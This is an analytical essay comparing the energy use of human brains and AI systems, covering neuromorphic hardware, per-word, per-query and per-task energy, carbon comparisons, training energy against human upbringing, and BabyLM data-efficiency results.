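DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the SyNAPSE programme in 2008 to build a computer similar to a mammal's brain in form, function and architecture. IBM's long-term goal for the programme was to build a machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that used 1 kilowatt. The programme's best-known product, the TrueNorth chip of 2014, had 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses and ran on 65 milliwatts. A machine with 100 trillion synapses would need about 390,000 of these chips, which would draw 25 kilowatts in total at 65 milliwatts each.

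TrueNorth performed 400 billion synaptic operations per joule, about a ninth of Olin-Ammentorp's lower estimate for the brain. That was impressive for its time, but few people found uses for the chip, and IBM no longer develops it. IBM's later chip, NorthPole, also keeps memory beside computation but replaces TrueNorth's spikes with ordinary matrix multiplication.

The Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023, did not achieve its goal of simulating the whole human brain, but it did produce working neuromorphic machines. The University of Manchester built SpiNNaker, a computer with a million simple processor cores, and Heidelberg University built BrainScaleS, which imitates neurons with analogue circuits.

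Their successors have had mixed results as efficient AI hardware. SpiNNaker 2 is on sale and is rated at 6.4 trillion operations per joule, slightly better than the H100's most favourable 8-bit rating, though neither figure was measured on a task. BrainScaleS-2 reaches only 9.3 billion operations per joule, about 300 times less than the H100's ordinary 8-bit rating. It is a research platform designed mainly for studying neurons rather than for efficient arithmetic, and it is made with an old 65-nanometre process.

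Intel's Hala Point, which combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, is among the largest neuromorphic systems. It can hold 1 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. The lower estimate for the human brain is roughly a thousand times as many synapses. Both programmes produced working chips, but neither matched the brain's scale or efficiency.

### Why so few people use these chips

One explanation is that the designs aren't good enough. Mamaluy and colleagues say most existing neuromorphic chips have too little throughput to train large models. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* adds that spiking networks are hard to train and that analogue memory is too variable and not dense enough. The paper favours a ferroelectric diode that can store several bits, which exists in a 2-kilobyte array. Even with 4-bit numbers, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 4 gigabytes, two million times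 as much.

The other explanation is that the industry is committed to GPUs. Olin-Ammentorp uses Sara Hooker's phrase "hardware lottery" for the way a method can succeed because it suits the hardware people already own. Researchers developed today's neural networks, and the software for programming them, on GPUs. A new chip has to run models designed for GPUs, usually with less mature software and an older manufacturing process. Preparing a model for the new chip may even require GPUs. IBM used eight H100s for two weeks to prepare the Granite model for NorthPole.

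NorthPole is a partial test of these explanations, because IBM solved much of the software problem. The chip runs a standard open model without losing accuracy, but it takes 84 cards to run a model that fits on one H100. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a 120-billion-parameter model would need 440 cards in 28 servers. This suggests that much of the problem is the design itself, especially the chip's small memory. A newer manufacturing process would help less than one might expect, because the type of memory NorthPole uses has hardly shrunk in recent generations.

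Lock-in is a better explanation for standalone battery-powered devices. These run small models, and each serves one user, so a GPU can't rely on batching. According to the University of Pennsylvania survey, neuromorphic chips are likely to find their first real market in sensors and robots, and are unlikely to work alongside GPUs in data centres soon. Loihi has already controlled an insect-sized drone from camera input to steering. Success in this market could save energy without much effect on the efficiency of the large models that people usually compare with the brain.

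### Benchmarks that could test the claims

MLPerf Power is an industry benchmark for the energy that complete AI systems use. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, ranging from tiny sensors to data-centre machines. Participants run the same tasks to a set accuracy, and the rules cover the whole system, including processors, memory and cooling where possible. Participants connect a power meter to smaller systems. The largest clusters are too big for this, so their owners combine readings from built-in sensors with estimates for networking equipment.

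The benchmark's rules would change some of the comparisons above. Tschand and colleagues warn against measuring only the accelerator, and against using a chip's rated power in place of the power it draws, because ratings often greatly overstate it. IBM's 2024 test counted only the accelerators' power for every system, and used a fixed power figure for every GPU. Adding a server that draws 615 watts when idle, as the servers in IBM's 2025 system do, would nearly double NorthPole's energy per token on the smaller model.

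New hardware also has to compete with improving software. Efficiency on older image and language tasks in the MLPerf Power benchmark has levelled off, but some recent language models became over 100 times as efficient in about a year, partly because engineers had only begun to optimise them. A new chip that beats last year's GPU result by a factor of ten may therefore have no advantage by the time it goes on sale.

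NeuroBench is a benchmark for neuromorphic methods, developed by a large group of academic and industrial researchers. One part scores algorithms independently of any chip, by measuring accuracy, memory use, how many neurons are inactive and how many synaptic operations a task takes. Another part measures the speed and energy use of complete systems. This separation shows whether a saving comes from a network that does less work or from a chip that does the same work with less energy. But the tasks are mostly small, such as recognising spoken words or predicting movement from brain signals, so a good score is weak evidence about large language models.

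To test NorthPole's claimed efficiency advantage over GPUs, engineers would need to run the same model on both, with the same accuracy, number of users and maximum delay, and measure the power at the wall socket. They would also need to repeat the test with more users and longer conversations, because NorthPole's small memory matters most under those conditions.

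## Energy per word and per task, human against machine

Engineers can compare two chips by running the same model on both, but a person and a language model share no program, so researchers have to compare the energy each uses to produce the same output. Altman has claimed that AI systems already use less energy than people to answer questions, and Olin-Ammentorp has claimed the same about producing words. These claims concern the present, so researchers can test them now by measuring energy use.

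### Six joules a word

Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a human uses 6 joules per word by dividing the brain's 20 watts by a median speaking rate of 200 words a minute. Most people speak between 100 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of 4 to 12 joules per word.

For the machines, he used ML.Energy, a public benchmark that measures the energy GPUs use to run language models. It gives energy per token, and he doubled the figures because a word takes about two tokens. The twelve models used clearly less energy per word than people, and a statistical test found that chance would produce such a difference less than one time in a thousand. But the test compares the models with a spread of human speaking rates that he assumed.

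### How batching changes the winner

The models' lead depends on batching, which spreads the energy of reading a model's parameters over many requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula for a batch of b requests:

energy per token = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

Here k is the energy the chip uses per step regardless of how many requests it serves, and m is the energy each request adds. Each token's share of k shrinks as the batch grows.

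Suppose that m is 0.2 joules and k is 20 joules. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of a particular model.

| Requests at once | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 40 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| No limit | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With one user, the machine uses nearly seven times as much energy per word as a person talking. It becomes more efficient than the person at a batch size of eight, and at a batch size of 100 it uses less than a seventh of the person's energy per word.

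A person can again use less energy per word than the machine if the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps that the user may never see, and each hidden token takes energy too. With 20 hidden tokens for each visible one, the model generates 21 tokens instead of one, and its energy per visible word at a batch of 100 rises from 0.8 to about 17 joules. A larger batch would not bring the machine back below the person, because even with no limit on batch size it would use 8.4 joules per word.

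Real models can use less energy than this. In the H100 measurements from *Inference for Reasoning Models*, an 8-billion-parameter model used 4.7 joules per token when handling one request at a time and 0.10 when handling 64 together, or 9.4 and 0.2 joules per word. Even if it generated 20 hidden tokens for each visible one, this fairly small model would use about 4 joules per word in the larger batch, still less than the human speaker.

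Twenty hidden tokens is also a lot for some tasks. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which turning on a model's thinking mode increased tokens per problem by only 21% to 75%, at almost the same energy per token. The ratio of hidden to visible tokens can be far higher when a hard problem has a one-line answer. The comparison with speech is also unfair to a reasoning model, because the figure of 6 joules a word is for a person who talks without stopping to think.

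The formula leaves out the length of the text the model reads. *Green AI* (2026), which measured models completing computer code, found that longer contexts consistently raised the energy per generated token, often with little improvement in the result. Large batches make each user wait longer for the next word. Olin-Ammentorp points out that the brain responds quickly and efficiently without batching. Language models mostly lose the advantage they have in data centres when they run on a robot or a private laptop, which serves a single user.

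### Energy per query

Google has published one of the most complete measurements of a chatbot in ordinary use. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, and the processors and memory that support them used 0.06. Machines kept idle for surges in demand used 0.02, and cooling and other overheads used another 0.02. If Google had counted only the AI chips in its most efficient data centres, the figure would have been 0.10.

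A brain runs for 43 seconds on 864 joules. If only the brain's energy counts, Altman is right about questions that would take a person longer than 43 seconds to answer. If the whole body's 100 watts count, the threshold falls to 9 seconds. A person needs well over 43 seconds to draft a letter but less than 9 to recall the capital of France.

To find the median energy per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They avoided the mean because a small share of prompts, including very long ones, use a disproportionate amount of energy. Their figure therefore represents a typical short exchange and is a poor guide to heavy use. It also leaves out training, the user's own device and the network outside Google.

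Elsworth and colleagues list several earlier figures for energy per query. In June 2025, Altman gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, without saying what he had counted. Epoch AI estimated 0.3 watt-hours from the likely size of the model and the chips it ran on. Alex de Vries estimated about 3 watt-hours in 2023, and a measurement of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, gave about 4 watt-hours without batching.

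| Figure | Watt-hours per query | Time a 20-watt brain could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI chips only | 0.10 | 18 seconds |
| Google, full accounting | 0.24 | 43 seconds |
| Epoch AI, estimate | 0.3 | 54 seconds |
| Altman | 0.34 | 61 seconds |
| De Vries, estimate | 3 | 9 minutes |
| BLOOM, no batching | 4 | 12 minutes |

The older figures are higher partly because models and chips have since improved, but the measurement method also affects the results. Two benchmarks of the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, differed sixfold in energy per prompt.

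### Counting the whole writer

The best-known comparison between people and AI measures greenhouse gas emissions instead of energy. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) concludes that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less than people per page of text and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

The paper estimates that ChatGPT emits 2.2 grams of carbon dioxide per query. Of this, 0.38 grams comes from an informal online estimate of the emissions from answering the query, and 1.84 grams is the query's share of training. The total for BLOOM is 1.6 grams. These figures exclude emissions from the engineers who built the models, and the figure for the human writer likewise excludes emissions from the writer's parents.

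The human estimate divides a person's entire yearly emissions by time. An average resident of the United States emits about 15 tonnes a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour. At an assumed 300 words an hour, roughly Mark Twain's pace, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes and accounts for about 1,400 grams, compared with 180 grams for a resident of India. Dividing these figures by the emissions per query gives ratios of about 80 to 900. The published ratios are higher, and the difference would make sense if a query produced about 400 words.

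The estimates for illustration are rougher. They assume that a professional takes 3.2 hours to make a picture, which is the average project cost of $200 divided by the average illustrator's rate of $62.50 an hour. Tomlinson and colleagues had no separate measurement for the image generator DALL-E 2, so they reused the ChatGPT figure.

Tomlinson had expected the opposite result. In an interview with UC Irvine (2023), his university, he recalled being fairly sure that AI was "an environmental blight". He still thought it was "a train wreck" compared with a word processor, but argued that the right comparison is a human collaborator, because that is the job AI does.

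### Objections and a reply

The industrial ecologist Stefan Pauliuk criticised the method in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*. His main objection was that a person's yearly footprint includes holidays, home heating and public services, which have nothing to do with writing a page. He would have counted food and the writer's office space. He did not dispute that AI produces text more efficiently.

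Handing a page to ChatGPT also does not save the 1,400 grams of emissions, because the person still heats a home and drives a car. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that people may use the freed time in ways that cause new emissions.

Pauliuk also objected that the comparison assumes equal quality and one query per page. People often generate several versions and choose one, while a writer's average speed already includes time spent on corrections. Tomlinson and colleagues left out revision because both human and AI text need it.

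That omission could change the result a lot. By the paper's own accounting, an American who spends a minute typing a prompt and a few seconds waiting for the reply is responsible for 30 grams, about 15 times the AI's emissions. Ten minutes of checking and correcting would add 285 grams. The page's total would then be about 320 grams, and the AI's advantage over a human writer would shrink from a factor of hundreds to about four.

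Tomlinson returned to the subject with Shaolei Ren, who had studied AI's water use. In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) defend counting all of a person's emissions, though they do not name Pauliuk. They argue that an employer rents part of someone's life and pays a wage that supports all of it, so the emissions from those hours should be attributed to the work.

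This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for emissions, but it doesn't measure how efficiently a person thinks. A writer who moved to a house that needed less heating would score better even if their writing stayed the same.

Ren and colleagues compared the energy people and AI models use to write, counting only household electricity for the people. By this measure, an American uses 0.85 kilowatt-hours to write a 500-word page, while Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, uses 0.020. The American uses 44 times as much energy as the model, and an Indian uses 3.4 times as much. They exclude the model's training and the person's education, and they do not adjust for quality.

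Their figure for Llama works out to about 140 joules per word, compared with 6 joules for a person talking. The table compares the model with the same person under different boundaries for which energy is counted. Writing at 300 words an hour takes 12 seconds per word, 40 times as long as speaking.

| Human energy counted | Joules per word | Llama-3-70B's energy ÷ human's |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, speaking | 6 | 23 |
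| Whole body, speaking | 30 | 5 |
| Brain, writing | 240 | 0.6 |
| Whole body, writing | 1,200 | 0.1 |
| Household electricity (US), writing | 6,100 | 0.02 |
| All energy used per person (US), writing | 121,000 | 0.001 |

The two middle rows are probably the fairest for a page of prose, because they include the energy of the person doing the work and time to think. On that basis the machine uses less energy, but by a factor of 2 to 9 rather than hundreds. The true margin may be larger, because the estimate for Llama, about 20 watt-hours per page, looks high. Two benchmarks of the similar Llama 3.1 measured about 0.3 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt, though they included less equipment and the replies may have been shorter.

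A LessWrong post by Jesse argues that a count of the brain's energy use should also include the solar energy lost in farming and digestion. One commenter replied that nobody blames a processor for the inefficiency of the solar panels that power it. Jesse answered that the source of the fuel matters to anyone deciding whether to automate a job. Each is right about a different question, since the cost of food affects the price of labour but not the efficiency of neurons.

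Programming may favour people more than writing does. Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development*. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites its team's earlier research as showing that language models probably emit about ten times as much carbon dioxide as manual development on comparable tasks. This need not contradict the results for writing, because counting only a writer's laptop, at 27 grams a page, instead of the writer's whole footprint would cut the estimate of human emissions about fiftyfold.

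### Long tasks, failures and retries

Energy per word is a poor measure for an agent, a system in which a model works through a task in many steps, running programs and revising its work. *AgentStop* (2026), which studies saving energy by stopping agents early, notes that coding agents often generate thousands or tens of thousands of tokens per task. When they search for information, they may read ten times as many tokens as they write. Most benchmarks for agents record tokens and time but not energy.

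Abkin and colleagues did measure it. They gave agents 29 tasks, from database queries to fixing bugs in software, and recorded the energy of the processors and the GPU. An automatic check, hidden from the agent, decided whether each attempt had succeeded. They then divided the energy of all attempts by the number of successes. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the result is

energy per completed task = energy of a successful attempt + energy of a failed attempt × (1 − p)/p

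At a success rate of one half, each completed task also carries the energy of one failure. At one quarter, it carries three.

The study compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the same models. Averaged over the tasks, the 4-bit versions used 6% to 16% less energy per token. But on some tasks they used more energy per completed task, up to 3.5 times as much. When summarizing sales by customer type, both versions of the model always succeeded, but the 4-bit version needed 59% more tokens, so it used 29% more energy despite using 14% less per token. On other tasks, the extra tokens came from badly formed commands, rerunning tests that had already passed, and wrong answers.

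Energy per token can mislead people about two versions of one model, and it is an even weaker guide to how a model compares with a person. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that two models of similar size differed 6.4-fold in the energy they used on the same set of programming tasks. It recommends judging models by the energy they need to perform well enough, because a model that uses little energy may be doing the tasks badly.

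The same formula can compare people with agents. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, or 72,000 joules of brain energy, and an agent uses 50,000 joules per attempt whether or not it succeeds. An agent that always succeeds uses less energy than the person, but one that succeeds half the time uses more, at 100,000 joules per completed task. The agent has to succeed about 69% of the time to match a person who never fails. If the person fails one time in five, the human figure rises to 90,000 joules and the agent needs a success rate of only 56%.

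The formula assumes that someone notices the failures. In many jobs a person has to read the result to do that, so the agent's energy total should include the energy that person uses to check each attempt.

Batching matters even more for agents than for single replies. With the illustrative values from earlier, an agent that generates 20,000 tokens at a batch of 100 uses 8,000 joules, which a brain uses in under seven minutes. If the agent runs alone on its chip, it uses about 400,000 joules, enough to run a brain for more than five and a half hours. Both figures leave out the energy of reading the input.

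### A fair test

A fair test would give people and an AI system the same tasks, chosen from work that people are paid to do. Judges who didn't know whether a person or the AI had produced each result would grade it against a standard set in advance. For both, the energy per successful result would include the energy used in all failed attempts, retries and human checking.

The researchers would measure electricity for the whole server and add a share of the cooling. Abkin and colleagues cite a study of one agent server in which GPU readings alone missed 41% to 45% of the energy. For the person, the researchers would record the working time and report the energy used by the brain and by the whole body separately. They would have to count both the machine's training and the person's upbringing, or neither.

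No published study appears to do all this. Published comparisons with people mostly cover short texts and assume equal quality, and the best measurements of agents include no people. The test would also have to fix the load on the machine, ideally by running once with a single user and once with a normal day's traffic, because in the earlier illustration, going from one user to 100 changes the energy per word fiftyfold.

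## The energy and data needed to learn

Energy per word and per task leaves out what it took to produce a person or a model able to do the work. Olin-Ammentorp equates training a 10-billion-parameter language model with 25 years of human life at the whole body's 100 watts:

100 watts × 8,766 hours per year × 25 years ≈ 22 megawatt-hours

This amount, one upbringing, is a convenient unit for comparing larger training runs with people.

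A model's training energy depends on the amount of text it is trained on as well as its number of parameters. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token of text. If H100 chips run at 35% of their rated speed and draw 700 watts each, 22 megawatt-hours is enough to train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 650 billion tokens.

Developers now train small models on far more text than that. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took 315 megawatt-hours to train. That is 14 times the energy of an upbringing. About half of it went to servers, cooling and other equipment around the chips. If the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed, the 247,000 chip-hours used would be enough to train the model on roughly 7 trillion tokens. Olin-Ammentorp's equivalence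 therefore seems to overstate the machine's efficiency, unless the model is trained on much less text than is now usual.

### A frontier model

The largest known training run, according to a summary that Epoch AI still had on its site in September 2026, is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may well have used more, but developers rarely publish such figures. An H100 has a rated speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per second, so at 35% of that speed the run would take

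5 × 10²⁶ / (0.35 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² chip-seconds

or 400 million chip-hours. At 700 watts per chip, that is 280 gigawatt-hours, or about 13,000 upbringings.

Epoch AI reaches a similar total, 310 gigawatt-hours, using a different method. It starts from 246 million chip-hours and assumes that the chips draw three quarters of their maximum power. It then multiplies the chips' energy use by 2.03 to account for other computing equipment and by 1.2 to account for cooling and power conversion. The total equals the energy of about 14,000 upbringings.

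The two estimates agree partly by luck. Epoch AI's chip-hours imply that the chips ran at 57% of their rated 16-bit speed, which is high for training, while the simpler estimate counts only the chips. Combining the slower speed with Epoch AI's other assumptions gives about 510 gigawatt-hours, or 23,000 upbringings. Epoch AI warns that its estimate relies largely on public statements by xAI, which are often vague.

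### Sharing the energy among copies

A person's upbringing produces one worker, but a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. If copies of Grok 4 did the work of more than 14,000 people, training the model would have taken less energy per worker than a person's upbringing does.

That break-even point is too low, though, because models go out of date much faster than people do. If a person works for 40 years after growing up, their upbringing comes to 0.55 megawatt-hours per year of work. To match this, a model that is replaced after one year would have to do about 570,000 person-years of work in that year.

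| Work done by all copies in one year | Training energy per person-year | Compared with a person's upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 person-years | 310 megawatt-hours | 570 times as much |
| 100,000 person-years | 3.1 megawatt-hours | 5.7 times as much |
| 570,000 person-years | 0.55 megawatt-hours | equal |
| 10 million person-years | 0.03 megawatt-hours | 0.06 times as much |

A popular chatbot could plausibly do that much. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026 (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). At 2,000 working hours a year, 570,000 person-years is 1.1 billion hours. A model with a billion users would therefore break even by saving each of them a little over an hour of work in the year. A model with a hundred thousand users could not break even, since it would have to do more than five years' work for each of them in one year.

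### Altman's comparison and the replies

On 20 February 2026 in New Delhi, Sam Altman made his remark about the energy it takes to train a human. His interviewer, Anant Goenka of The Indian Express Group, had cited claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a phone several times. Altman replied that the comparison should leave out training for both humans and AI and count only the energy each uses to answer a question.

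MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* quotes Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, who wrote in reply that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. He said technology should "quietly recede into the background". He objects to making the comparison at all, so better energy figures would not resolve his objection.

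A further, practical objection is that parents don't raise children to do office work, and a person whose job a chatbot takes over has already grown up and still needs food. Training a model therefore adds to the world's energy use even when the model needs less energy than a person for the same work. The comparison can show which of the two learned more efficiently, but not how much energy a company saves by replacing a person with a model.

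Altman may have chosen the comparison less favourable to his own side. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word prompt, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A human body, at 100 watts, uses that much in 22 seconds. Because the chatbot's figure includes training, the person's should include the 22 megawatt-hours used during their upbringing. Spread over a career of 80,000 hours, that adds about 270 watts for each hour worked. At 370 watts, a person would have to answer within 6 seconds to use less energy than the chatbot.

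This result depends on the chatbot having many users, and it applies to short exchanges, not to agents' long tasks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* that Altman's figure for the energy a ChatGPT query uses predates GPT-5 and its successors.

### What counts as training

Counting only the brain's 20 watts, instead of the whole body's 100, gives 4.4 megawatt-hours over 25 years. If we instead count all the energy that society uses per person, Epoch AI's figures for the United States work out to 81 megawatt-hours a year, or about 2,000 over 25 years.

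| Energy counted for the person | Megawatt-hours in 25 years | Upbringings in Grok 4's final run | Upbringings if development used ten times as much in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 4.4 | 71,000 | 710,000 |
| Whole body | 22 | 14,000 | 140,000 |
| All energy used per person (US) | 2,000 | 150 | 1,500 |

The last row is in one respect the fairest comparison with a data centre's electricity use, because it includes heating, transport and schools, but it also includes much that is unrelated to learning.

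The last column allows for experiments and failed runs, which use most of the computing time in AI development. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the chip-hours for Olmo 3 went to development, such as testing settings, trying different data mixtures, and doing runs that failed. The final runs used 16% of the total energy of 12.3 gigawatt-hours, which includes the energy used to generate artificial training data. Morrison and other researchers had earlier put development's share at about half for simpler models. The share has grown because developers now train a model in more stages, and each stage needs its own experiments.

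Companies closer to the frontier show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending, and the shares of energy may differ because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If Grok 4's final run used a tenth of the energy that went into developing the model, counting the rest would raise the break-even point from 570,000 to 5.7 million person-years of work. Attributing all of that energy to Grok 4 overstates its share, though, because later models benefit from the same experiments.

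Human training also has failures. Many people train for years to become concert pianists or professional Go players, and few succeed. If one in a hundred reaches the required level, a fair estimate of the training needed to produce that one should include the training of the other ninety-nine. Including failures makes little difference for tasks that nearly every adult can do.

### Evolution

Altman also wanted to count the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Their energy would make Grok 4's look trivial only if it were all assigned to one person. Those ancestors produced everyone now alive, much as one training run produces every copy of a model, so their energy should be divided among the 8 billion people living today. At one upbringing per ancestor, that adds about 12 upbringings to each living person's own, for a total of 13 or 14. Training Grok 4 took as much energy as 14,000 upbringings,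 which is still about a thousand people's worth when ancestors are included.

The total would be much larger if it included the animals from which humans evolved, but evolution is probably not training in the same sense. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying up to 2 bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 59,000 times as much. The genome can therefore contain a plan for growing a brain and rules by which the brain learns, but not the strengths of a person's synapses.

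The nearest equivalent to evolution in AI development is the choice of a network's structure and training method. Anyone who counts evolution toward what a human needs to learn should also count decades of AI research, including failed runs, toward what a model needs. Evolution may still have given children a large head start by building in useful assumptions about objects, people and speech, which could be one reason they need so little data.

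### Words heard and words read

Language models are trained on thousands of times more words than children hear. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla was trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. They count each of its 1.4 trillion training tokens as a word. If a word is two tokens and a child hears 100 million words by age 13, the ratio is nearer 7,000.

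This gap in data may explain most of the gap in energy. For a model of fixed size, training energy is proportional to the number of tokens. If xAI could have taught Grok 4 the same things with a seven-thousandth of the text, the final run would have taken about 44 megawatt-hours, or about as much as two human upbringings. The match is rough, because Grok 4's training differed from Chinchilla's, but it suggests that sample efficiency matters more to the energy of learning than any likely improvement in chips.

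The BabyLM competition began in 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) describes the competition's central question as how a computer can learn language from limited input. Competitors train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. They may choose their own text or use a supplied collection, which includes speech addressed to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles.

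*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 round, which received 32 models. For the first time, the organisers limited each model to ten passes through its training text, because the previous year's models had improved with more passes and children do not hear the same sentence hundreds of times. The table gives the average score on tests of grammar, general knowledge, keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, and other language tasks.

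| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a 2019 design | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner (best version) | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winner among new entries, 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

No new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new rules. The winner of the smaller track beat it by one point. The organisers also scored how closely the models resembled people in other ways, such as whether the words that surprise human readers are also ones the model rates as unlikely. On these measures, the best new entry in the smaller track did much better than GPT-BERT.

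On a test of grammar, some of these models came close to Llama 70B, which was trained on vastly more text, but they fell short of people on a broader set of language tasks. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children at recognising breaches of conversational rules, such as irrelevant answers.

The models also could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in their prompt. The circuits for this seem to develop only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is more than the competition allows even with ten passes over the training data. A child who has heard 100 million words can usually learn a simple game from one demonstration.

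Small models learn their limited abilities with very little energy. The larger version of GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. On an H100 running at 35% of its rated speed, this training would take under an hour and use 0.65 kilowatt-hours, about what a human body uses in six and a half hours at 100 watts. The actual figure could be higher because small models often leave a chip partly idle, but even ten times that energy is less than a child would use in three days at that rate. When trained on about as many words as a child receives, the model therefore uses far less energy than the child, but it also learns much less from those words.

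### What children get besides words

Comparing only word counts may understate models' efficiency relative to children, who also get data from seeing, hearing, touching and moving. Moravec's figures for the retina are a million nerve fibres, each signalling ten times a second. If each signal carries one bit, two eyes deliver 20 million bits a second, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes over 13 years at 14 waking hours a day. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10¹² bytes at four bytes per token. By this count, the child has received about 100 times as much data as the model.

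Much of that visual data is repetitive, since one moment usually looks like the next. People born blind learn to speak fluently and reason as well as anyone else without any of it. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, later learned language through signs spelled into her hand, and earned a university degree.

These cases show that children can learn language without a huge stream of images, but not that words alone are enough. Blind children hear tone of voice and handle the objects people talk about, and Keller had touch, smell and the memory of 19 months of sight and hearing. A child also acts on the world and gets an immediate response, unlike a model trained on a fixed collection of text.

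BabyLM has tested some of these additions, so far with little success. Models that learned from captioned pictures generally scored lower on language than models that learned from text alone. The only new entry in the 2025 picture track scored 49.0, against 55.8 for the best baseline. These results are weak evidence about whether vision helps models learn language. The competition supplied preprocessed images, which may have held the models back, and a captioned still photograph is a poor substitute for what a child sees.

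Another new track allowed a larger "teacher" model to help train a smaller "student". In the winning system, the student completed a story and the teacher graded it for coherence, readability and creativity. The student scored 54.4, barely above the 54.1 of the organisers' own system and well below GPT-BERT. It also benefited indirectly from the enormous amount of text used to train the teacher, which did not count towards the student's word limit.

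### Is sample efficiency improving?

On the BabyLM tests, GPT-BERT scored higher after training on 10 million words than GPT-2 did after 100 million, so five years of better design cut the data needed by more than a factor of ten. If researchers kept cutting it by a factor of ten every five years, they would close a 7,000-fold gap in about 19 years.

Two designs are too few to fit a trend, so this calculation mainly shows how little data there is. The organisers trained GPT-2 as a simple baseline, and more careful tuning might have narrowed the difference. The tests cover fairly basic abilities, and a method that reduces the data needed to learn grammar may not do the same for physics. The 2025 round also produced no progress on the language tasks in the 100-million-word track.

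The yearly results don't form a consistent series either, because the organisers have changed the tests and the limit on rereading. The 2026 round adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and lets competitors use pictures or a teacher model in the main tracks. To measure a trend, researchers could fix a set of tests and a target score, and record each year the fewest training words any model needed to reach it.

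BabyLM is also weak evidence about the largest AI companies, which have had less reason to make their systems learn from less data while they could collect more. Olin-Ammentorp notes that new sources of training data are becoming scarce. If so, companies will have a stronger reason to work on the problem, and past progress could be a poor guide to future progress.

### Learning after deployment

Brains learn while doing other things, with no separate training phase. A person can remember a new colleague's name within seconds, strengthen the memory during sleep and build up a skill over months. Toyoizumi and colleagues write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. According to Olin-Ammentorp, one reason is that the brain changes only the regions involved in an experience. Standard training adjusts all of a language model's parameters,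 and he knows of no method for large models that efficiently selects which parameters to change and works as well.

The later stages of Olmo 3's training indicate how much energy it takes to change a model that has already learned language. Teaching the 32-billion-parameter version to follow instructions took 5.7 megawatt-hours, as much as a human body uses in six and a half years. Teaching it to reason through problems took 98 megawatt-hours, 17 times as much, because the model learned largely by practice. It wrote huge numbers of attempted solutions, averaging over 10,000 tokens each, and generating them used 87% of the energy. A person uses almost no extra energy to practice, because the brain's power use is nearly constant.

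Developers can avoid retraining by putting new information in the model's prompt. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so the system has to supply the information again whenever it is relevant, and longer prompts take more energy to process.

A developer can retrain a model once and copy the result to every running instance, whereas each person has to learn a new procedure separately. If each person needs an hour, at 100 watts, 57,000 people use about as much energy learning it as Olmo 3's developers used to teach the 32-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. If only one office needs the change, teaching the people takes far less energy.

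## Forecasting gains from better algorithms

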